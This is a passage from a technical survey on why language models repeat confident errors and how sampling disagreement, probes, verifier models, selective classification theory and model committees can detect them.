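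Nearly all of the strongest models' remaining errors can be ones they repeat with confidence. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested frontier models on the American law school admission test. On an official test of 77 questions, the models gave the same answer in all five samples 92 to 97% of the time, and they repeated their few errors in all five. On another 1,037 questions, majority voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers.

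Unanimous answers can therefore be worth checking. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 55 to 59% of the questions in three medical benchmarks, and 13 to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Uncertainty sampling would skip questions with unanimous answers, which is a reason to reserve some labels for confident answers, as Lakkaraju and colleagues do.

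### What the fall in AUROC means

Tan and colleagues then measured how well existing scores detect each kind of error. For each model, they built two test sets with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ and the range across four models and both sources of questions.

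| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, self-consistent | Llama-3.1-8B, inconsistent | All models, self-consistent | All models, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the same source | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, trained on the other source | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

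The drop in semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.46, the most striking result in the table, follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors have an entropy of 0, so no correct answer can have a lower one. The AUROC can therefore be at most 0.5, which it reaches when every correct answer also has an entropy of 0 and every comparison is a tie. If the model varied on 8% of its correct answers, those answers would have a higher entropy than the errors, and the AUROC would be 0.92/2 = 0.46. Two of the eight results are slightly above 0.5, presumably because the entropy was computed from a different set of samples.

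Darshan and colleagues acknowledge the same circularity in their comparison. Their measure of disagreement was almost perfectly correlated with the measure they had used to sort errors into repeated and varying ones. With that measure of disagreement, the two groups differed by 0.35 to 0.46 in AUROC. When they compared the wording or meaning of the full responses instead, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and test set.

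These measures still compare one sample with another, so Darshan and colleagues added a stricter test with two diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer over many steps. A detector that used only the steps of a single run scored between 0.60 and 0.79 on the repeated errors. It scored higher on the varying errors in all six comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only four.

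The most informative rows in Tan and colleagues' table are those for the probes. Token probability also partly depends on the definition of a self-consistent error, since an answer that fills all 15 samples must have a high total probability. The probes don't have this problem, and they were trained on the same kind of error they had to detect. Their AUROC was still 0.06 to 0.14 lower when the errors were self-consistent. The model's hidden states contain some sign of these errors, but a weaker one than for other errors.

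### A probe on a second model

A second model may detect an error that the model that made it barely detects. Tan and colleagues feed the question and the first model's answer into a second model, the verifier, and train a separate probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is (1 − λ)*s*₁ + λ*s*₂, where *s*₁ comes from the probe on the original model, *s*₂ comes from the probe on the verifier, and λ is the weight that works best on a validation set. The verifier reads the answer only once, so the method takes far less computation than drawing more samples.

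The second probe raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when training and test questions came from the same source, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different sources. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to models rarely sharing these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But this is a single pair, and the second model is five times the size of the first, so it may know more of the answers. Their comparison of verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B suggests that a verifier's size contributes more than its difference from the original model. The model's own probe scored 0.83 on SciQ. Adding a small verifier from the Llama family raised this to 0.85, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.88, though the large verifier alone scored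 0.87. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight on the original model's probe was zero.

A tester cannot use a larger verifier if the target is already the strongest model available, and two strong models may share more errors than this pair did. The method also needs correctness labels for training, including labels on self-consistent errors, which a search guided by uncertainty is least likely to supply.

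Another option is to use evidence from outside any model. *Unanimously Wrong* asked its medical questions again, adding retrieved passages that contradicted the consensus. The majority answer changed in 14 to 27% of cases where it had been wrong and 3 to 6% of cases where it had been right. This separates wrong answers from right ones only moderately (AUROC 0.64 to 0.73), but the content of the passages clearly mattered. Irrelevant documents changed 1% of the wrong answers, and an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 it was tried on.

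Huang and colleagues also had little success with methods that add no information. They tried five on Llama-3-8B, including self-correction and voting over ten samples, and none removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors. A prompt to admit uncertainty removed 5.6% of them but also lost about a third of the correct answers.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) studies what concentrates errors on one answer by running the same Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning. The models have a switch that turns this reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Comparing models of different sizes or families cannot isolate the cause, because they also differ in how they were trained. Althoubi ran the 8B and 32B versions in both modes on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, drawing eight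 answers per problem at temperature 0.6. With four other models added for comparison, the study covers 74,944 answers.

The *collision index* is the chance that two wrong answers, drawn at random from a model's samples on one problem, are the same. If *n* of the samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, then

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

If a model gives four identical wrong answers and one different one, *C* = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. *C* would be 1 if all five wrong answers were identical and 0 if they were all different. Althoubi averages *C* over all problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers.

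The table shows how the index changed when reasoning was switched on. It also shows the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
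| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13, but only six of the ten confidence intervals exclude zero. If the switch made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. This figure overstates the certainty, because the comparisons involve only two models on the same problems.

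A more serious objection is that the model solves the easier problems when reasoning is on, so the index is computed on a harder set. On MATH-500, the index for the 8B model covers 117 problems with reasoning off and 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine cases that had enough problems to compare, by a median of 0.12, so the change in problems explains little of the effect. The 8B model also produced fewer distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning on (339 instead of 522), but this is weaker evidence because a model that makes fewer mistakes would produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

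Concentrated errors should make majority voting less useful, because a vote discards wrong answers most easily when they are scattered. But the spread of wrong answers can affect the result only on problems that the model mostly gets wrong, and reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 37% to 14% on average. (Both figures include problems with no right answer among the samples, which voting cannot correct.) The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, taking the majority answer from eight samples instead of using a single sample corrected about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for those that did not.

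Althoubi also tested whether giving more weight to confident samples would improve the vote. Across seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after Althoubi corrected for the number of tests. Only five did before the correction, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56% of the rest.

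### How fewer errors can be harder to flag

As a model becomes more accurate, its errors can become harder to detect, because the easily detected ones disappear first. Suppose a small model makes 40 errors on 100 questions, 30 of them inconsistent and 10 self-consistent. A larger model makes only 5 inconsistent errors but the same 10 self-consistent ones. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, its overall AUROC is the average weighted by the number of each, which is 0.78 for the small model and 0.60 for the large one. Abstaining whenever the samples disagree would catch 30 of the small model's 40 errors, but only 5 of the large model's 15.

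Besides this change in the mix, wrong answers to the same problem also matched more often in Althoubi's experiment. Agreement ranked errors slightly less well with reasoning on, but it remained useful in both modes. For the 8B model, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four benchmarks combined, with similar falls for the 32B model. When Althoubi compared the reasoning models as a group with the others, the difference disappeared.

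Other scores may not carry over between modes. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For the 8B model, a high probability for the answer's own tokens raised the predicted chance of a correct answer with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. Althoubi's explanation is that the reasoning has already settled the answer, so the probabilities of the final tokens show only how firmly it was settled. The 32B model showed no such reversal, and Althoubi gives no margins of error for the fitted weights. Still, a tester who switches reasoning on should recheck the scores on labelled questions.

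### What makes a wrong answer so stable

Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, but they test neither. The first is intuitive because a model should learn to repeat a false claim with confidence if many texts repeat it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. This result fits the first explanation but does not establish it, because the study did not vary how often the training data repeated each misconception.

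In a controlled experiment, a strong pattern in accurate training data was also enough to produce confident errors. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on accurate descriptions of half of them. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ rose, every detection method they tried got worse at spotting the models' errors, and at ρ = 0.9 most of the methods failed.

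The same may happen in large models. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Wang and colleagues found that models including GPT-5 were more self-consistent when the things named in the question and in their answer often appeared together in Wikipedia articles. A model that links Japanese names with baseball might make the error about Noto for this reason.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes that errors persist because the model never stored the fact or cannot retrieve it. Some of Huang and colleagues' data fit this. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong about obscure facts, the first token of the right answer typically ranked 42nd among its candidates, compared with 6th for better-known facts. But a missing fact doesn't explain why the model repeats the same wrong answer. A model that lacks a fact could guess differently each time, and base models, which have had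 only their initial training on text, mostly do.

This points to *post-training*, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why post-training could matter. Suppose a base model gives its most frequent answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Initial training rewards better predictions of text, and lowering the model's confidence would improve its predictions, so initial training should remove the excess confidence. Training that rewards preferred or correct answers doesn't push the model to make this correction.

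Their measurements across more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style mostly agree. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, meaning their self-consistency matched their accuracy, but post-trained models were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the one trained on human-style preferences was much worse calibrated than the base model or the version trained only on example answers.

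Huang and colleagues used 22,267 factual questions to test Llama-3.1-8B before post-training and after each stage of it. The base model made 63 errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The number rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after preference training, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Confident correct answers became more common too, but the share of confident answers that were wrong grew from 4% to 13%. The paper's tables give different counts for the same base model, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

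Standard preference training always rewards widening the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one, even when the model has no knowledge of the subject. Huang and colleagues also tested whether this causes confident errors by capping the gap while training Mistral-7B. After eight passes through the data, the capped model made 35% fewer confident errors than the standard one. After a single pass the difference was only 2%, so the cap matters mainly when preference training is long.

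Some newer training methods need no labels because they reward the model for matching the majority answer among its own samples. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that this drives the model towards its initial majority answer, whether right or wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model given too much of this training ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every problem. Its self-consistency was then nearly perfect but carried no information about correctness.

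Althoubi's two modes share the same weights, so post-training cannot account for the difference between them. Reasoning must contribute something, but it does not always make answers more uniform. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Reasoning may therefore concentrate errors only in models whose post-training has already made their answers more uniform. Testing this would require running Althoubi's comparison on a model before and after post-training.

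## When disagreement provably marks every possible error

Repeated samples from one model can agree on a wrong answer because nothing guarantees that any of them is right. Learning theorists have studied a setting that has this guarantee, in which the disagreement is between *rules* that each label every possible input. The learner starts with a fixed collection of rules, the *class*, and discards those that contradict the labels it is given. If the class contains the correct rule, any label on which all the remaining rules agree must be correct.

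Suppose the questions in a pool have obscurity scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Also suppose a language model answers every question below some unknown score correctly and every other question incorrectly. Each possible threshold *t* defines a rule that gives label 0 ("the model is right") to questions that score below *t* and label 1 ("the model is wrong") to the rest. Finding the correct threshold locates the model's knowledge boundary.

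### Where to ask and where to abstain

The *version space* is the set of all rules in the class that are consistent with the labels so far. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs that at least two of those rules label differently.

Suppose an expert finds that the model is right on a question at 0.3 and wrong on one at 0.6. Every consistent threshold is above 0.3 and no higher than 0.6. All of these thresholds imply that the model is right up to 0.3 and wrong from 0.6 upwards, so those labels are certain. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the thresholds disagree. At 0.5, for example, a threshold of 0.4 implies that the model is wrong, while one of 0.55 implies that it is right.

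An active learner therefore needs labels only between 0.3 and 0.6. The standard algorithm, CAL, is named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who proposed it in 1994. It goes through a stream of inputs and requests labels only for those in the disagreement region. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes its principle as never requesting a label that the learner could deduce from information it already has.

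Each label can halve the interval if the pool contains a question near the interval's middle. The table assumes that the true threshold is 0.40.

| Question labelled | Verdict on the model | Interval still in doubt | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Wrong | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.375 | Right | 0.375 to 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 0.4125 | Wrong | 0.375 to 0.4125 | 0.0375 |

Two more labels bring the width below 0.01, while random selection from the whole pool would need about 200 labels. CAL's label count falls between those of the two methods, because it labels questions in the disagreement region as they arrive. Each of CAL's labels removes about a third of the interval on average, if the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere inside it.

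The same region also determines when to abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyse a classifier that follows any rule in the version space but abstains throughout the disagreement region. It never makes an error, because the correct rule is in the version space and all the rules there give the same label outside the region. They call this perfect learning, which is selective classification with zero risk. In the example, the classifier initially abstains on 30% of questions and predicts whether the model is right on the rest. After the five further labels, it abstains on 1%.

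El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more often. If another strategy gives a label at 0.5, some consistent threshold implies the opposite label. That threshold might be the true one, so the strategy can't guarantee that its label is correct. The optimal rule is therefore stricter than the usual practice of setting a cut-off on a confidence score. At 0.31, about 97% of the consistent thresholds imply that the model is right, but the perfect classifier still abstains.

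The guarantee of zero errors holds however the labelled and new questions were chosen, though the share of questions the learner can answer depends on which ones arrive. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a stream of inputs into which an adversary may insert examples of its choice. If the learner must always answer, it can make unlimited errors even on a threshold problem, because the adversary can keep picking points on which either label is still possible. The learner can avoid those errors if it is allowed to abstain.

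### How many labels it takes

A classifier that abstained on everything would also make no errors, so the guarantee is only useful if coverage is high. For a finite class of |*F*| rules and *m* randomly chosen labels, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage is at least

1 − (|*F*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*m*

with probability 1 − δ. With 100 possible thresholds, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the classifier answers at least 92.8% of questions.

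For infinite classes, coverage can be zero no matter how many labels the learner has. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which a straight line separates points on two arcs that bulge towards each other. The learner can be certain of a label only inside the polygon formed by the labelled points on one arc. A new point on that arc falls outside the polygon, so the classifier always abstains.

The *disagreement coefficient* measures how favourable a problem is. For each *r*, some set of rules differs from the correct one on at most a share *r* of inputs, and at least two of these rules disagree on some share of inputs. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that share of disagreement to *r*, over all *r* above some minimum. Thresholds that differ from the true one on at most a share *r* of questions lie between *t* − *r* and *t* + *r*. They disagree on a share of at most 2*r*, so the coefficient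 is 2. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the same value.

The coefficient limits how much of the pool the remaining rules can disagree on once they are all nearly correct. If the coefficient is small, the disagreement region shrinks along with the error of those rules, so reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% takes about as many additional labels as reducing it from 10% to 1%. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes this as an exponential improvement over random labelling.

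If the coefficient is large, the saving can nearly disappear. Suppose a model is wrong on exactly one of 1,000 equally common topics. The candidate rules for any two topics differ on only 0.2% of questions, but together the candidate rules disagree about the whole pool, so the coefficient is 1/0.002 = 500. Active learning has to check the topics one by one, which takes about 500 labels on average, while random selection with repeats takes about 1,000.

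The coefficient is seldom known for realistic problems, and according to the University of Washington notes, it is often impossible to calculate without convenient assumptions, such as evenly distributed data. The pool matters too. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, compares learners that can only select inputs from a pool with learners that can create their own, for rules that divide the inputs by a flat boundary. On some distributions, the number of labels needed to reach a target error ε grows with log(1/ε) for learners that create inputs and with 1/ε for learners restricted to a pool, even an unlimited one. On better-behaved distributions, the pool learner needs nearly as few labels but may need an enormous pool. A tester whose pool has gaps may therefore do better to write new questions.

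### When labels are noisy

Real labels rarely fit a rule perfectly. The retests by Aijaz and colleagues showed that a question near the boundary can get a different label the next time. With such labels, the version space would soon be empty, because every threshold would contradict some label.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, therefore keep every rule whose error rate on the labels is within a margin of the lowest. They set the margin so that, with high probability, the best rule in the class is among those kept. Their classifier abstains wherever any two of these rules disagree, and their active learner requests labels there. The guarantee is weaker than before because the classifier, whenever it answers, matches the best rule, including that rule's mistakes.

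Their main result is that three properties imply one another:

- The disagreement coefficient grows at most as a power of log(1/*r*).
- The abstention rate falls roughly as 1/*m*, down to a level set by the best rule's error.
- Their active learner needs exponentially fewer labels than random selection, apart from a term that depends on that same error.

So if this learner saves many labels on a problem, the classifier can also answer most questions on it. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv do not show this for every kind of active learner, and they note that turning an arbitrary one into a reliable abstaining classifier is harder.

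Noise increases the amount of abstention. If *R*\* is the best rule's error rate and θ the disagreement coefficient, their upper limit on the abstention rate is θ*R*₀, where

*R*₀ = 2*R*\* + 11*A*/*m* + 6√(*AR*\*/*m*)

and *A* grows with the complexity of the class and slowly with *m*. Suppose the best threshold is wrong on 5% of questions. With unlimited labels, *R*₀ approaches 10%, so the classifier may abstain on up to 20% of questions. With 10,000 labels and 95% confidence the limit is 56%, and with 300 labels it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Actual abstention may be much lower, but a tester with a few hundred labels can't rely on the theorem to show it.

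Some of this abstention is unavoidable. In one of their examples, the correct label is always 0, and two rules each wrongly flag a different 5% of inputs. The rules are equally accurate, so a classifier that must match every best rule has to abstain wherever they disagree, which is 10% of inputs. Noise also limits the label savings. Active learning reduces the number of labels needed for high precision from about *R*\*/ε² to (*R*\*)²/ε², leaving out logarithmic factors and the coefficient. If the best error rate *R*\* is 5%, active learning needs about a twentieth as many labels, and that ratio stays the same as the target error ε shrinks.

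*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) describes a learner that no longer requests labels for the same inputs on which it abstains. The learner keeps a set of functions that estimate the probability of label 1. For each input, it finds the lowest and highest estimates. If both are on the same side of 0.5, it predicts a label. If both are within a small distance γ of 0.5, it abstains without requesting a label, because the outcome is close to a coin toss. It requests a label only in the remaining cases. With γ = 0.05, a range of 0.70 to 0.90 leads to a prediction, 0.47 to 0.54 to abstention, and 0.30 to 0.80 to a label request.

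Zhu and Nowak separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty and request labels only for questions where a label could reduce the uncertainty. They prove that the number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε), without assuming any limit on the noise. They also construct problems where a learner wastes its budget on nearly random labels if it requests one whenever it cannot tell whether the probability is above or below 0.5. A search for a knowledge boundary could waste labels in the same way on questions that a model answers correctly in about half its samples.

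The drawback is that a prediction is no longer safe just because the classifier didn't abstain. Zhu and Nowak count each abstention as 0.5 − γ of an error, so their classifier abstains only when its prediction would be little better than a guess. It will still label an answer "wrong" when there is only a 60% chance that the answer is wrong. Anyone who needs very few errors would want it to abstain much more often.

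### Do language models meet the conditions?

For language models, a rule in this theory can be either a small predictor of whether one fixed model is right, like the thresholds above, or a language model that maps questions to answers, with several models forming a committee. In both cases, the zero-error guarantee requires that the class contains the correct rule, that the committee represents every consistent rule, and that its members fit the labels.

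For a committee of language models, the correct rule would be a model that answers every question in the pool correctly, and a tester who had one would not need to search for errors. For a predictor, the correct rule has to describe exactly where the model fails, and a simple class can easily miss part of the pattern. Suppose the model in the threshold example is also wrong on questions between 0.10 and 0.12, perhaps because of a common misconception. After the labels at 0.3 and 0.6, every consistent threshold implies that the model is right there, so the guarantee of zero errors no longer holds. The active learner never discovers these errors, because it requests no labels where the thresholds agree. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) avoids the standard analysis of CAL for a related reason, since it runs the algorithm on sets of rules that may not contain the best one. A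 few random checks in the region of agreement would give the tester some chance of noticing such errors.

A richer class is more likely to contain the correct rule, but its rules also disagree more. El-Yaniv and Wiener test whether to abstain on a new point by adding it to the labelled data, once with each label. If the class can fit the data both times, the classifier must abstain. Linear probes on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points, unless the points have some special arrangement. With 300 labels, the perfect classifier for these probes would therefore abstain on practically every new question.

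Better results are possible in narrow domains. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that translates questions about geography into database queries and answers only when all mappings consistent with its training examples agree. From examples for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", the system can deduce the translation of "area of Ohio". On the GeoQuery test set it made no errors and recovered 59% of the full queries, even though the data violated the assumptions of the proof. Its success depends on a regular structure in which the meaning of a question is the sum of the meanings of its words. Isolated facts lack that structure, since knowing one footballer's sport doesn't determine another's.

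Even if the class contains the correct rule, a committee that represents only part of the version space can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the true threshold is again 0.40, the labels are those at 0.3 and 0.6, and the committee consists of the thresholds 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, which all fit the labels. For a question at 0.45, all three predict that the model is right, but it is wrong. The full version space would have marked this question as doubtful. The committee disagrees only between 0.50 and 0.55, so the learner asks about a question at 0.51. The model gets it wrong, which eliminates 0.52 and 0.55. With only one member left, there can be no disagreement, and the search stops. The final threshold of 0.50 fits every label but misjudges all the questions between 0.40 and 0.50, a tenth of the pool.

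Agreement no longer guarantees correctness here. A larger committee is less likely to agree on a wrong answer if its members are a random sample of the version space. Three thresholds drawn evenly from between 0.3 and 0.6 would all give the input 0.45 the same label a quarter of the time, and ten would do so 0.2% of the time. Khani and colleagues need only two mappings, because they choose the second at random from around the first and the mappings output numbers that would almost never match by chance. Language models are far from a random sample of consistent rules, because they learn from much of the same text and can share mistakes.

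*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) bases a committee's guarantee on a different assumption, that *s* of the *k* models are safe, though which ones is unknown. In each round, its algorithm samples an answer from a random model and accepts or rejects that answer based on the probabilities the models assign to it. If no answer is accepted after a set number of rounds, the algorithm abstains. The guarantee limits the algorithm's risk relative to that of the safest *s* models. The method helps if some models are reliable, but it cannot expose an error that all of them make.

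Language models used as they are don't meet the requirement that committee members fit the labels. In the threshold example, one label settles many other questions because it eliminates rules. With fixed models, an expert's verdict settles only the question it answers, and the models disagree just as much about the next one. The tester therefore no longer saves labels and can't count on coverage growing as labels are added. Discarding models that make mistakes would soon empty the committee, because a model with 80% accuracy has only about a 1% chance of getting 20 independent questions all right.

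The tester can instead fit a small predictor to the models' answers, which restores the link to the labels but again requires a class that contains the correct rule. *Unanimously Wrong* needs no such class. It uses labelled questions to set thresholds for abstaining on medical questions, with a statistical limit on the error rate among accepted answers. The limit applies to those answers as a group, so an individual answer can still be wrong even when all the models agree on it.

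## Disagreement among several language models

If one language model answers that Masahito Noto plays baseball and another that he plays football, the tester knows without a label that at least one of them is wrong. Comparing models can therefore expose an error that one model repeats in every sample, unless the other models make the same error. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes disagreement as a strong reason to check an answer, but agreement as only weak evidence that it is right, since models share training data. In the migration work it reports, the earliest known case of a wrong translation passing unnoticed was found when a second model, tried only to save money, disagreed on one item.

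### How to build a committee

Query-by-committee needs members that differ even though they learn from the same labelled data. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes the usual ways to achieve this: drawing several models at random from those that plausibly explain the labels, or using methods such as bagging, which trains each member on a different resample of the data.

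For large language models, the main options are copies of one model, several models from one developer, and models from several developers. Copies differ most if each is trained from scratch with its own random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. Few testers can afford that. A cheaper method is to train several *LoRA adapters*, small sets of added parameters that modify a model while its original parameters stay fixed. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained five adapters on the same data but varied their size, their learning rate, the parts of the model they modified and the resampling of the examples.

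Existing models need no training, only one more answer per question from each. But their disagreement is harder to interpret than disagreement among adapters. Adapters are variants of the model under test, so when they disagree, that model's answer is in doubt. When two separate models disagree, the one that is wrong may not be the one being tested.

### Vote entropy and the entropy split

The standard score for votes is *vote entropy*, which *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) credits to Dagan and Engelson (1995). If *V*(*y*) of the *K* members give the answer *y*, then

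vote entropy = −Σ (*V*(*y*)/*K*) ln(*V*(*y*)/*K*)

Vote entropy is 0 if all members agree. Five models that split 3–2 score 0.67 nats, and five that split 3–1–1 score 0.95. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, as for semantic entropy. *Unique Rashomon Sets* warns that duplicate members can distort the score. Suppose three models split 2–1, which gives 0.64 nats. If the tester adds two near-copies of a model from the majority, the split becomes 4–1 and the score falls to 0.50, although the copies add no new opinion.

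Votes also ignore how sure each member is. If the members return probabilities, the entropy of their average prediction *p̄* splits into two parts:

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*K*) Σ *H*(*p*ₖ) + (1/*K*) Σ KL(*p*ₖ‖*p̄*)

The first part is the average entropy of the members. The second measures how far the members are from their average, and researchers call it BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes it at every token from a set of LoRA adapters. The table shows both parts, in nats, for two members answering a yes-or-no question.

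| Probability of "yes" from each member | Vote entropy | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Depends on how ties break | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.51 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Manchingal and colleagues object to pooling a committee's predictions because the average alone can't show whether the members disagree. Two members that are each split 50/50 between two answers have the same average as two that are certain of opposite answers. The first two make identical forecasts, while the other two disagree as much as possible and one of them must be wrong.

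This helps avoid questions whose answers are inherently random, but the disagreement term alone misses some errors. If a question has one right answer and every member is split evenly between two candidates, the committee lacks the knowledge and will be wrong about half the time, yet the disagreement is zero. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) makes the general point that average member entropy includes any ignorance that all members share, so BALD understates epistemic uncertainty. The last row of the table shows a worse case, in which two members are certain of the same wrong answer and every measure is zero.

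### What copies of one model disagree about

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much ignorance such committees share. They compared the members' average loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, with the loss of the pooled prediction. They call the improvement from pooling the *spread*, which is zero if the members always agree. Any remaining loss above the lowest achievable level comes from errors that pooling does not remove, including those all members share.

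The public models tested included families whose members differ only in their random seed. According to the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the spread by roughly 24 to 37% and the remaining avoidable loss by 42 to 53%. Larger models therefore disagree less, as Kirsch (2025) and Rosso and colleagues (2025) had each observed, but their disagreement reflects a larger share of their avoidable loss. The size of that share is uncertain because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss.

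Sharing training among committee members saves compute, but it greatly reduced their spread in tests on a small model. Copies that shared the first half of their training and then continued separately kept about 37% of the spread of fully separate runs. Copies that separated at 62.5% of training kept about 30%, and LoRA adapters added at the same point had between a quarter and a half of that, or roughly 8 to 15%. Rewarding the members for differing helped little, because it increased the spread mainly by making each member worse. These figures are for predicting ordinary text, and the loss of spread may be different for factual questions. Still, if a base model learned during its initial training that Noto plays baseball, its adapters will probably all repeat it.

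Manchingal and colleagues found their five adapters useful for deciding when a model should answer. Under their rule, the model answers only if one option's lowest probability from any adapter exceeds every other option's highest. If option A ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 and B from 0.1 to 0.3, the model answers A. If A ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and B from 0.1 to 0.5, it returns both. With three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the rule gave a single answer on 73 to 91% of multiple-choice questions, and 89 to 98% of those answers were right. The rest were wrong even though all five adapters clearly agreed. When the researchers corrupted the passage that came with a question, the share of single answers fell from between 87 and 92% to between 65 and 71%, so the adapters still agreed on most questions despite the missing evidence.

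### How often two models accept the same false claim

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) analyzes *false agreement*, in which two models accept the same false claim. For each false claim, let *E*₁ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, and define *E*₂ the same way for the second model. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the average of the product *E*₁*E*₂ is the rate of false agreement, FA.

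The covariance of the two errors is FA − *p*₁*p*₂. Their correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Solving for FA gives

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

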